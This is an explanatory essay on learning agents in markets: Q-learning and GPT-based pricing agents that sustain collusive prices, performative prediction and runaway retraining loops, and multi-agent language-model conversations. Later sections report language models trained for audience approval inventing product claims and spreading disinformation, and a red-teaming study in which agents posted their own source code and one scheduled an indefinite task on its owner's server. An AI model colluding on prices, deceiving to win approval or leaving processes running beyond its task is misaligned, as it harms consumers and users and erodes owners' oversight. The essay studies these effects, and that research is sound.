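One rival explanation for the high prices is that the learners do not find out what a lower price would earn. Calvano and colleagues themselves discuss a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learners chose quantities instead of prices. These learners held back output, and thus raised prices, even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes later showed that short-sighted learners reach the competitive price if they update their estimates for every price in each period,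 including those they did not charge. Abada and Lambin also traced high prices to insufficient exploration. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the algorithms Asker and his colleagues used explore mechanically, and that learners that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes a mechanism called spontaneous coupling, which needs neither threats nor memory. The learners' estimates move together because both learners have the same experiences. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, let defection be the low price, and suppose α is 0.1 and both learners rate cooperation at 2 and defection at 2.5. Both defect, each earns 1, and their ratings of defection fall together. After four rounds these ratings drop below 2, and both learners switch to cooperation, which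 pays 3. From then on, each learner tries defection only rarely, at random. Each trial pays 5, but it takes about four of them to raise the rating of defection back above 3. If each learner tries defection once in 50 rounds, the pair cooperates for more than a hundred rounds on average before one of them switches back to defection. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes how phases of cooperation then alternate with phases of defection.

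These explanations lead to different predictions for the forced-deviation test, at least if the agents' policies are frozen during it.

| Why prices are high | Rival's reaction to a forced cut | Does undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit collusion | Price war, then recovery | No, whatever form it takes |
| Too little exploration | May be absent or arbitrary | Yes |
| Spontaneous coupling without memory | None | Yes |

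The price war that Calvano and colleagues observed therefore suggests that coupling between memoryless agents is not the whole explanation, but either tacit collusion or poor exploration could still be the cause. Den Boer and his co-authors constructed pairs of strategies that are neither equilibria nor reward-and-punishment schemes but still pass the test. When one agent is forced to cut its price, its rival also cuts, prices then return to their earlier level, and the forced cut loses money. They concluded that a proper test must check every possible deviation, which they did for a market with two prices.

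### Checking every deviation

With 15 prices there are far too many strategies to list, but dynamic programming can find the best one against a partner whose reactions are known. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, froze their policies, and used this method to find each agent's most profitable strategy against its partner.

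The original pattern held up. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut lost money in 92% of them. But the best plan earned an agent 17.5% more, on average, than its learned policy. Both agents were already playing a best response in only one pair. The rival's reactions thus deter a single cut followed by a return to the old policy, but they do not deter a longer plan that anticipates them. The agents never discovered such plans because their exploration had faded.

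Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced agents to raise their prices to the monopoly level, which a colluding partner should welcome. In 960 pairs the rival responded by dropping its price, and prices then recovered as they had after a cut. Epivent and Lambin had found the same earlier. This finding alone does not rule out punishment, because a rule that punishes any departure from the usual prices can be part of an equilibrium. In 914 of the pairs, however, all 225 states led back to the same price or price cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

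The agents learned no proper threat, although their table of 225 states could represent one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso fitted a hand-written grim-trigger rule into the same table. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learners' strategies coincide with grim trigger. The trained agents did not respect such threats either. When they faced a grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating, 77% undercut it within four periods, which ended its cooperation for good.

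The two studies disagree about how often agents play a best response. Calvano and colleagues found that, at the prices the agents reached, both did so in about half of the sessions, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that this check covered only single price changes, although Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's learned strategy. Unlike Calvano and colleagues, they stopped training after two million periods and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods. When they trained five pairs under the original rules, the gain from the best plan shrank to 10.4%, but five pairs is a small sample. Running the same calculation on the original 1,000 sessions would largely settle the disagreement.

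How well high prices hold up depends on what changes in the set-up. Training for ten million periods instead of two million barely lowered them. Giving agents 200 prices to choose from instead of 15, with the same amount of training, cut the average mark-up over the Nash price from 64% to 23% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. Prices fell further when agents trained in separate sessions were paired with learning switched off, which cut the mark-up from 67% to 13% on the same scale. In an earlier experiment by Calvano and colleagues, re-matched agents kept learning, and their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

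Slow learning is a practical obstacle to collusion. At one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Firms could train agents in simulation first, but the re-matching results suggest that much of what an agent learns there would not carry over to a new rival.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for an effect of pricing software at German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from prices. They tested each station for structural breaks, which are sudden, lasting changes in measures of pricing behaviour such as how often the station changed its price. In an early draft, they counted a station as an adopter if several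 measures had breaks within four weeks of one another. About 30% of stations met this criterion, most of them in mid-2017.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when its local market is changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters as an instrument, something that makes the station more likely to adopt but should not affect its margin in any other way. This isolates the part of adoption that comes from headquarters' decisions.

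The margin between retail and wholesale prices rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021). The first working paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) put the rise at 9% for these stations and at 28% in markets with two stations that had both adopted. If only one of the two had adopted, margins did not change. The percentages are first estimates, not published figures, but the 2024 version shows the same pattern, with margins rising only when all local competitors adopt.

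Better demand prediction alone does not easily explain this pattern, since it should also help a station with no rivals or one that adopts alone. The pattern is consistent with softer competition between algorithms, but it does not show how competition softened, because nobody could force a station to cut its price and record the reaction. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, also raise the possibility that stations coordinate through a common software supplier. That mechanism would differ from two programs learning to respond to each other, and a regulator would look for evidence of it in contracts and data flows rather than in the algorithms' reactions.

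### Language models as price setters

Language models avoid the long training that makes Q-learners impractical. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in essentially the same market. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and could communicate only through prices.

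The researchers varied only the end of the opening instructions. One version, P1, warned against actions that undermine profitability. The other, P2, invited risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. In 21 runs each, both versions led to prices above the Nash level. P1 prices were higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, while P2 prices averaged 1.69. When asked whether a lower price sells more, P1 agents answered correctly in all 20 trials, so they did not need to be told how demand works. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, a model released two years later. Its average price was 1.79, with profits about halfway between the Nash and monopoly levels.

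The agents' notes provide evidence about motive that Q-values cannot. Of the 88,419 sentences in the notes, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect behaviour, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and erased its other notes. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average. Using a sentence about undercutting instead lowered the price by 0.038, so erasing the notes cannot alone explain the effect.

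Tacit collusion requires firms to expect a price war if they undercut a rival, and the rival to be willing to wage one. Fish and colleagues estimated how agents responded to each other's prices. After the rival cut its price by 0.20, a P1 agent cut its own by about 0.02 in the next period and, if the rival's cut was permanent, by about 0.04 in the long run. A firm that permanently cut its price by 0.20 from the monopoly level would therefore raise its profit from 0.338 to about 0.39 a period and keep it there. This extrapolates from small price changes, and a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. But when a P1 agent was paired with a P2 agent, the P2 agent charged less and earned more. The P1 agents seem to expect a punishment that their rivals would hardly carry out, so their high price is partly a mistake.

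*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the same prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and reproduced the effect of wording but not the price levels. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, and 76% of P1 runs ended above the Nash price. But P2 prices averaged below the Nash price, and no P2 run reached the monopoly price. GPT-4's high prices under both prompts may therefore reflect that model as much as language models in general.

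In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether high prices survive when the agents differ. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1 and set an agent's patience by telling it the time horizon over which to maximise profit.

| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
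| One with full price data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One large model, one small model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Two short-sighted agents priced competitively, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts. Calvano's impatient Q-learners nearly did the same. However, when Fish and colleagues told P2 agents that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, prices stayed at 1.69 and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. The results may differ because an instruction to prefer earlier profit is weaker than a short horizon, which rules out later profit altogether. Keppo and colleagues add that their experiments do not identify how the agents collude, but argue that high prices harm consumers whatever the mechanism.

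Agents may also collude in auctions and financial markets. In repeated first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, Fish and colleagues' agents bid roughly the item's full value when their instructions stressed that higher bids win more often, but often bid well below it when the instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which simulated securities speculators that used Q-learning sustained profits above the competitive level. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, in which language models colluded explicitly by sending one another messages. This suggests that most pricing experiments, which bar communication, may understate the problem.

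### Laws about agreements

Competition law mostly targets agreements between rivals, not high prices as such. Calvano and colleagues' programs left no trace of an agreement, since nobody instructed them to collude and they communicated only through prices. A merchant who asks a language model whether it will collude may be told no, as Fish and colleagues were by ChatGPT. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, the US Justice Department's acting deputy assistant attorney general for criminal enforcement, told an antitrust conference that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad was warning firms to understand their pricing software, but he did not say whether two programs that respond to each other's prices have made an agreement. Calvano and colleagues think enforcement has one advantage, since authorities can demand a pricing program and test it in a simulated market. But if they test it with only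 a single forced price cut, they could mistake a program that returns to its old price after any disturbance for one that punishes undercutting.

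## Rewards that come from other agents' responses

Customers in the pricing experiments followed a fixed formula, so only the sellers learned. Real customers adapt too. Someone who has bought a badly made toy trusts the next advertisement less, and a shopping assistant built on a language model may pick different sellers after an update. A reward is endogenous when other adaptive agents produce it. Sales, votes, clicks, search rankings, AI judges' scores and upvotes on platforms where only agents post can all be endogenous. In chess, the rules fix the reward, and checkmate counts as a win however often a player has used the same trick.

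A reward that stands in for something else is subject to Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose a program grades essays by counting long words, because good writers happened to use more of them. Students soon fill their essays with long words, and grades rise while the essays get no better. The program never changes, though, so a teacher who notices the problem can fix it once.

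Graders who adapt to what students write can make the writing better or worse. If they tire of long words and start marking them down, students either write better or find another trick. Graders can also get used to long words because every essay now contains them, and come to expect more. Much depends on what graders learn from. They find out whether an essay's advice was right if they have to act on it, but not if they only compare essays with one another.

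### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out the mathematics for a single learner. Performative prediction means learning from data whose distribution changes in response to the learner's own deployed model. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the applicant a high interest rate to cover it, which makes default more likely. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of the data that people produce once a model with parameters θ is in use.

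A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss, or average error, when each model is tested on the data it would bring about. Stable and optimal models can differ. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts that an event has probability 1/2 + θ for a certain type of person, and the true probability is 1/2 + μ + εθ, where μ is the person's own leaning and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence.

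Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. A model that ignores its influence predicts 70%, which raises the true probability to 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74% and the probability to 74.8%, and with further retraining both settle at 75%. This is the stable point, where θ = μ/(1 − ε). The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) and predicts 83.3%, which is higher than the true probability of 76.7%. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because its prediction pushes the event further from 50/50 and so makes it easier to predict.

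Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

In this general condition, ε is the most the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, β is the most the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters move by one unit, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If a model predicts a single number and its loss is the squared error, β equals γ, so the condition requires that raising the prediction by 1 moves the outcome by less than 1.

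Retraining can fail if any part of the condition is missing. Suppose the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 when it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. Such jumps occur wherever people act on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold, and their actual chance jumps at that threshold. Retraining can also fail when the loss has no curvature, however weak the model's influence, because it sends the model to one end of its range and then to the other. Neural networks also break the curvature assumption, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can still converge for them under a somewhat different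 assumption about the distribution map.

Retraining can converge to a bad model. If the model has only a weak influence on the data, the stable and optimal models are close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which the only stable model is the worst one available. In a simple version, the loss is θ²/2 − θz, and using the model makes z equal to 0.6θ. The best choice for any given z is θ = z, so each retraining shrinks θ to 60% of its last value, and θ converges to 0. But once z responds to the model, the loss is θ²/2 − 0.6θ², or −0.1θ², which is highest at 0.

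### Two shops that retrain

Suppose a toy shop's model forecasts weekly sales, and the shop puts that many toys on display. The display itself attracts buyers, so a forecast of x leads to sales of 10 + 0.6x. The shop retrains on those sales every week, which gives the rule

x′ = 10 + 0.6x

where x′ is now next week's forecast. The forecast settles at 25, because 10 + 0.6 × 25 is 25, and each week reduces any error to 60% of its size.

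A second shop opens across the street and retrains in the same way. Seeing the toy in one window also makes people want it in the other, so each shop's sales rise by half of the other's forecast:

x′ = 10 + 0.6x + 0.5y

y′ = 10 + 0.6y + 0.5x

Adding the two lines shows that the average forecast m follows m′ = 10 + 1.1m. Subtracting them shows that the gap between the forecasts shrinks to a tenth of its size each week. The eigenvalues are 1.1 and 0.1. If both forecasts start at 25, they rise to 37.5, 51 and 66 over the next three weeks and pass 220 in the tenth. The only pair of forecasts that would match sales is −100 toys each, and the shops' forecasts move away from it. Each shop's loop would be stable if the other shop kept its forecast fixed. Because the gap shrinks, a manager who compared the two forecasts would find nothing wrong.

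*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives a general condition for retraining to converge when each agent's data depend on everyone's models. Its examples include navigation apps whose routes jointly determine the traffic they forecast, and universities whose admission rules jointly shape applications. Each agent has a ratio εβ/γ, where ε now measures the response of that agent's data to all the models together. Retraining converges to a single stable equilibrium if the squares of these ratios add up to less than 1. In the toy example each ratio is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or 0.78, and the squares add up to 1.22. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. If the cross-effect were 0.39, the sum would be 1.02, but the larger eigenvalue would be 0.99 and the forecasts would still settle.

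At such a stable equilibrium, each agent's model is the best one for the data that appear, but no agent accounts for how its own model changes those data, as it would at a Nash equilibrium. Narang and colleagues could find Nash equilibria efficiently only under much stricter conditions, and they left open which kind of equilibrium serves everyone better.

The toy shops' forecasts keep rising because each one pushes sales up. Forecasts that push the outcome the other way can also cause instability. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies agents that all predict the same outcome and influence it, much as investment funds do when their trades move the price they forecast. The agents converge if their learning steps are small enough, and in this model the stable point is also the optimal one. But for any fixed step size, there are settings in which learning becomes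 chaotic once the agents' combined influence is large enough. Small steps therefore may not keep a market stable as more forecasters enter, for much the same reason that a crowd of route planners overshoots.

Farina and Perdomo showed that a learner can avoid some of these failures by picking at random among several models. They proved that if a no-regret algorithm produces the models, an even mixture of them becomes performatively stable for any distribution map, and that this also holds for several agents. In the cut-off example, if the learner predicts slightly above 1/2 or slightly below it with equal probability, the data contain as many 0s as 1s, and no single prediction does better on those data.

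They suggest that this explains why common methods such as gradient descent prevent runaway loops. In the toy example, the guarantee is less reassuring. If neither shop could forecast more than 200 toys, both forecasts would climb to 200 and stay there. Sales would then be 230, so 200 would be the best forecast allowed and the pair would count as stable. The cap would stop the runaway, but at eight times the level where one shop alone settles.

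### Moloch's Bargain

Unlike the forecaster in the retraining models, which aims for accuracy, a seller or campaigner aims to win people over, and accuracy may get in the way. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win the approval of simulated audiences and measured how honest the models remained. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with about eight billion weights each. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social-media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source in every task.

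Another model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages that the model being trained had written from the same source, wrote down its thoughts and chose one. In the first method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model further on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The second, text feedback, also trained it to predict each character's thoughts about the messages.

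The table gives the results for text feedback on 1,024 new sources per task. The gain is the share of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version, minus 50%. The last two columns give the share of messages that another OpenAI model, gpt-4o, flagged as misbehaviour.

| Task and misbehaviour | Model | Gain (points) | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
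| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misbehaviour rose in five of the six rows. In the elections task, populist language also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's speeches and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. The audience characters saw only the pitches, so they could not detect the invention, and a pitch with an appealing false detail could win.

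El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales misrepresented products 5.7% more often than before, while the one that gained 5.9 points did so 14.0% more often. Some of the percentages also reflect small counts. Under text feedback, Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation was from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13. The rise in its social-media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

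The detector's labels cover more than their names suggest. For disinformation, gpt-4o checked whether a message contained figures that were not in the source, so a post that gave a death toll of 80 when the article gave 78 would count. El and Zou checked 20 messages by hand for each kind of misbehaviour, and the detector's labels mostly matched theirs, but it missed 4 of 10 cases of encouragement to unsafe acts. Only ten messages per category were harmless, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent, higher than the total rate of misrepresentation. False alarms alone would produce an increase only if training also made honest messages look more suspicious. El and Zou averaged three runs of the detector, which shows how consistent it is but not how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

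An experiment with people recruited online checked the results from simulated audiences, but only for sales. Participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. The gain in persuasion therefore carried over to people. The experiment did not show whether the false claims helped, and participants had no product to return if a claim proved untrue.

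El and Zou also trained models with a second simulated audience, described by age, education and income instead of biographies. Training again made the models more persuasive. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. The harmful behaviors a model learns thus seem to depend on who rewards it, and larger models might learn different ones.

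The experiment also leaves out the feedback a real market would have. The audience's model never changed, so no customer learned to distrust the pitches, and each seller trained on contests between its own messages. The results show which way a first round of training moves a model, so calling this a race to the bottom assumes that later rounds would go the same way.

### WildRegistry: when the chooser keeps records

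*Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed such a market for longer. Its simulation, WildRegistry, replays six months of real search requests to 100 websites, each with its own content agent. Each content agent writes a short profile, which a user agent reads to decide which sites to consult before it sees any documents. Ten of the sites could rewrite their profiles after every simulated day, using only the records of their own past service, while the documents behind the profiles stayed the same.

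Over 60 days, the ten sites increased their exposure in the final answers by 48.6%, while the chosen sites' match to the requests fell from 51.9 to 50.7 on a standard 100-point score. The profiles barely changed over the last 20 days, and Guo and colleagues compare the result to the fixed point in performative prediction. Like the toy shops at their cap, the market was stable but worse for users than if nobody had adapted. Because exposure is limited, sites gain it at each other's expense, and a site that claims more than it can deliver can displace one with better answers. Guo and colleagues also tried four standard ways of rewriting profiles that did not learn from past service, and none gained much exposure or harmed users.

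They then let the platform use its delivery records, which show whether the user agent had cited a site's documents in its answer. The Credit rule adds evidence to a site's profile that the site had answered a similar request before. The Withhold rule takes a request away from a site if the site has changed its profile and the user agent has chosen it at least twice for similar requests without ever citing it.

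| Rule | Match quality | Exposure of the ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| No site rewrites | 51.9 | 5.1 |
| Ten sites rewrite | 50.7 | 7.6 |
| Rewriting with Withhold | 50.9 | 7.1 |
| Rewriting with Credit | 52.1 | 6.4 |
| Rewriting with both | 52.8 | 7.3 |

Under both rules, users were better off than if no site had rewritten its profile, and the ten sites kept about 90% of their gain in exposure. For one request about the history of golf tourism in Spain, Academia.edu had won a place with a rewritten profile but had not delivered on similar requests. The platform gave the place to the Guardian, which had delivered on them.

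The content agents also changed their behaviour. At the end, the share of their claims not backed by any delivery was 43.8% lower than without the rules. When Guo and colleagues removed the evidence and showed the user agent only the profiles, those written under the rules still led to choices 2.5 points better than those written without them. The rules had changed what the content agents learned from, because sites that delivered received more requests on the same topics and so had more evidence for honest claims. Giving the user agent the full record of past service worked much less well, lowering quality by about 5 points in a 30-day comparison.

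The harm from rewriting varied between runs. In two further replays, rewriting lowered quality by 0.4 and 1.2 points, and the two rules again raised it above the level without rewriting. An AI model also judged which documents were relevant, and in the main experiment a single model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, played every agent. Citations are harder to fake than claims, but sites can still optimise for them. When Guo and colleagues let the ten sites rewrite their documents too, the rules still helped, but quality in the 30-day comparison was 52.0, below the 52.6 measured when no site rewrote anything.

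### Models that reward models

If AI assistants come to do much of the buying, as El and Zou expect, sellers trained on simulated buyers will enter a market much like their training. The buyers' tastes will then matter as much as the products. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models acting as evaluators recognise and favour their own texts. El and Zou raise a related doubt about text feedback, in which a model learns to predict what an audience thinks. The model may pick up the audience's style, and the audience may then prefer its messages for that reason alone.

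One of their side tests fits this suspicion. They trained gpt-4o-mini to please an audience of characters with biographies, whom gpt-4o-mini also played. Text feedback did worse than rejection fine-tuning on both tasks they could run, though it had usually done better with the other models. A model that already shares the audience's style has less of it to learn, but it also shares the audience's knowledge, and the test cannot separate the effects of the two. The detector came from the same developer as the audience model, so they may also share blind spots, and the detector may fail to flag messages that please the audience.

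Two models that reward each other can agree on the wrong target. Suppose human readers want answers of 100 words, but model A writes 140 and model B writes 180. Each model judges the other and gives its highest score to answers as long as its own, and each round of training moves a model halfway to the length its judge prefers. After one round, both write 160 words and give each other full marks. Nothing in the training pulls their average towards 100, so their answers stay 60 words too long.

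If each judge prefers answers 5% longer than its own, both models lengthen their answers by 2.5% a round, and the average length doubles in about 28 rounds. The two models agree throughout, so anyone who took agreement between judges as a sign of quality would see no problem.

Evidence from outside the pair can stop the drift if it has enough weight in each update. If readers want 100 words and their preference has a weight of 20%, with the other model's preference making up the rest, the answers settle at 125 words. With a weight of 6% for readers, the answers settle at about 460 words, and below about 4.8% they keep getting longer.

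## Conversation and approval among language-model agents

El and Zou's sellers changed because training on an audience's choices changed their weights. Language models in use are rarely trained between messages, so any reinforcement among agents built on them has to happen through the text they exchange.

### How text closes the loop

When two agents exchange messages, each message becomes part of the text the other reads before replying, and so changes what the other is likely to write next. Over a long conversation, both agents help write the text they respond to.

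Approval can act as a reward in this loop. If B's praise for one of A's proposals makes A's next proposals more like it, B has reinforced A's behaviour without changing A's weights. This requires that A already tends to do more of what others praise. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, note that researchers generally trace sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its partner, to training on human ratings. Two sycophantic models will often express approval of each other.

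The effects can outlast a conversation if the agents keep notes, because a remark that an agent saves can shape what it does later. OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs many of the agents discussed below, stores an agent's personality, instructions and memories in text files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software loads the main files into the model's context at every turn and that the agent can edit all of them, including its instructions. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes such agents as adapting mainly through memory and context.

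These effects occur only if an agent reads what the others wrote. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which four agents shared a storage space. Two of them held complementary halves of a computation, and nobody had told any of the agents that the others existed. With one model, the agents found and used each other's partial results in 50 of 50 runs, but in only 1 of 50 after the researchers removed the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting". A second researcher rebuilt the environment from a written protocol and got the same two figures.

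### Imitation, approval and shared defaults

Two agents that sound more and more alike may be imitating each other, copying what is in the context whether or not anyone approved of it. They may be responding to approval, each doing more of what the other praised. Or they may be drifting, without influencing each other, toward habits that the same training gave them both.

A small model shows why these are hard to tell apart. Suppose each language model has a default number of compliments per message, and moves part of the way from that default towards the number in the message it has just read. Model A's default is 2 and it moves half of the way. Model B's default is 10 and it moves a tenth of the way. In conversation they settle where

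a = 2 + 0.5 (b − 2)

b = 10 + 0.1 (a − 10)

which gives about 5.8 compliments for A and 9.6 for B. B has pulled A nearly half of the distance between their defaults, while A has barely moved B. Two copies of A settle at 2 and two copies of B at 10, and they would do so whether they imitated each other strongly or not at all. A conversation between copies therefore reveals where a model tends to go, but an experimenter has to pair different models to see how much each one influences the other.

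Testing the effect of approval requires a different method, because praise usually arrives together with the message being praised. The experimenter can keep the messages the same and change only which ones receive praise.

### Where long conversations end up

The best-known conversations between copies of a model appear in Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models (May 2025), which reports the company's pre-release tests. Anthropic connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and let them talk freely for 30 turns, repeating this 200 times. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the end most conversations were about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit phrases, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation. Anthropic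 had not intentionally trained the model to do this, and called the result the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

Ko and Geiping cite a possible explanation from a writer named Alexander, in which each model replies slightly more warmly than its partner did. If every message were 10% warmer than the last, warmth would grow about seventeenfold over thirty messages. That would be a runaway loop like the one between the two booksellers, and it would explain why the conversations went so far in one direction. But two other results in the system card limit how much it can explain.

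When Anthropic let the models end the conversation, they stopped after about 7 turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had not reached the emoji or the silence, so the final state depended partly on a rule that kept them talking. The same state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which an auditor gave Claude specific tasks, some of them harmful. Claude could evidently reach this state without a partner set up to chat freely, which suggests that its own defaults were a large part of the cause.

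Later models often settle on other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third party's summary of tests in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topic for several models in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was consciousness (about 72% of conversations), for Opus 4.6 performativity (about 46%), and for Haiku 4.5 the conversation itself (about 50%). Only 35% of Opus 4's conversations were mainly about consciousness, probably because this count gives each conversation one main topic, whereas the 2025 figure included any conversation that explored the subject. If the summary is accurate, the topic changes from one version of a model to the next, which is easier to explain as a default acquired in training than as a general law of conversation.

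Ko and Geiping ran the comparison suggested by the small model. They had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Some pairs were copies of one model, and others were different models. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the average for the topic, and compared where the final messages lay. When both sides were copies of one model, their final messages lay in a region typical of that model. This happened again when the researchers repeated selected debates, and when both agents were neutral discussants.

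It is less clear how distinct the regions are. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own end points. They conclude that the regions are separate because every model scores above 1. But the score always exceeds 1, even when regions overlap, because the squared distance between two sets includes the spread of both. Two models with identical end points would score 2, and four of the eight models in their table score below that. The plots of the conversations are better evidence of separation, because they show the conversations starting together and moving apart over the turns.

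In the mixed debates, the models moved towards each other's regions by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little but strongly influenced its partners, which took up habits such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was easily influenced. These pairs behaved much like A and B above. Since the two sides were told to disagree, imitation seems a more likely cause than approval, although the design does not separate the two.

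Agents with separate memories and duties can also become less alike. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents on the chat service Discord, built on four different models, through about 10,500 messages and 70,000 turns of activity. The text the agents produced on their own initiative grew more distinct from one agent to another. They also took different social positions, with one agent addressed most often and another addressing others most often. Because the study only observed a live system, it can't show how much of the difference came from the models, the memories or the people around them.

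### Nine days of conversation

Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, Discord access and control of their own virtual machines, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Among other things, they tested whether agents could get stuck in a loop. A false alarm had inspired this test. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down, but a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going.

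The researchers then tried to produce a loop on purpose. In one attempt, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to compare notes with another, Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. It sorted out the confusion and ended the exchange after about six minutes.

The attempt that lasted used an explicit rule that whenever one agent posted, the other had to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The researcher supplied an opening question about how agents coordinate. Ash and Flux kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a reusable skill, and Flux scheduled a task to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

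Shapira and colleagues see the protocol as a new goal that the agents defined for themselves. But the opening question had already pointed the agents towards it, and because they had to end every reply with a question, neither could close the conversation without disobeying. The exchange was also slow, at sixty thousand tokens in nine days, or about 6,700 a day. The scheduled task is more worrying, because it would have kept running on the owner's server after the conversation stopped.

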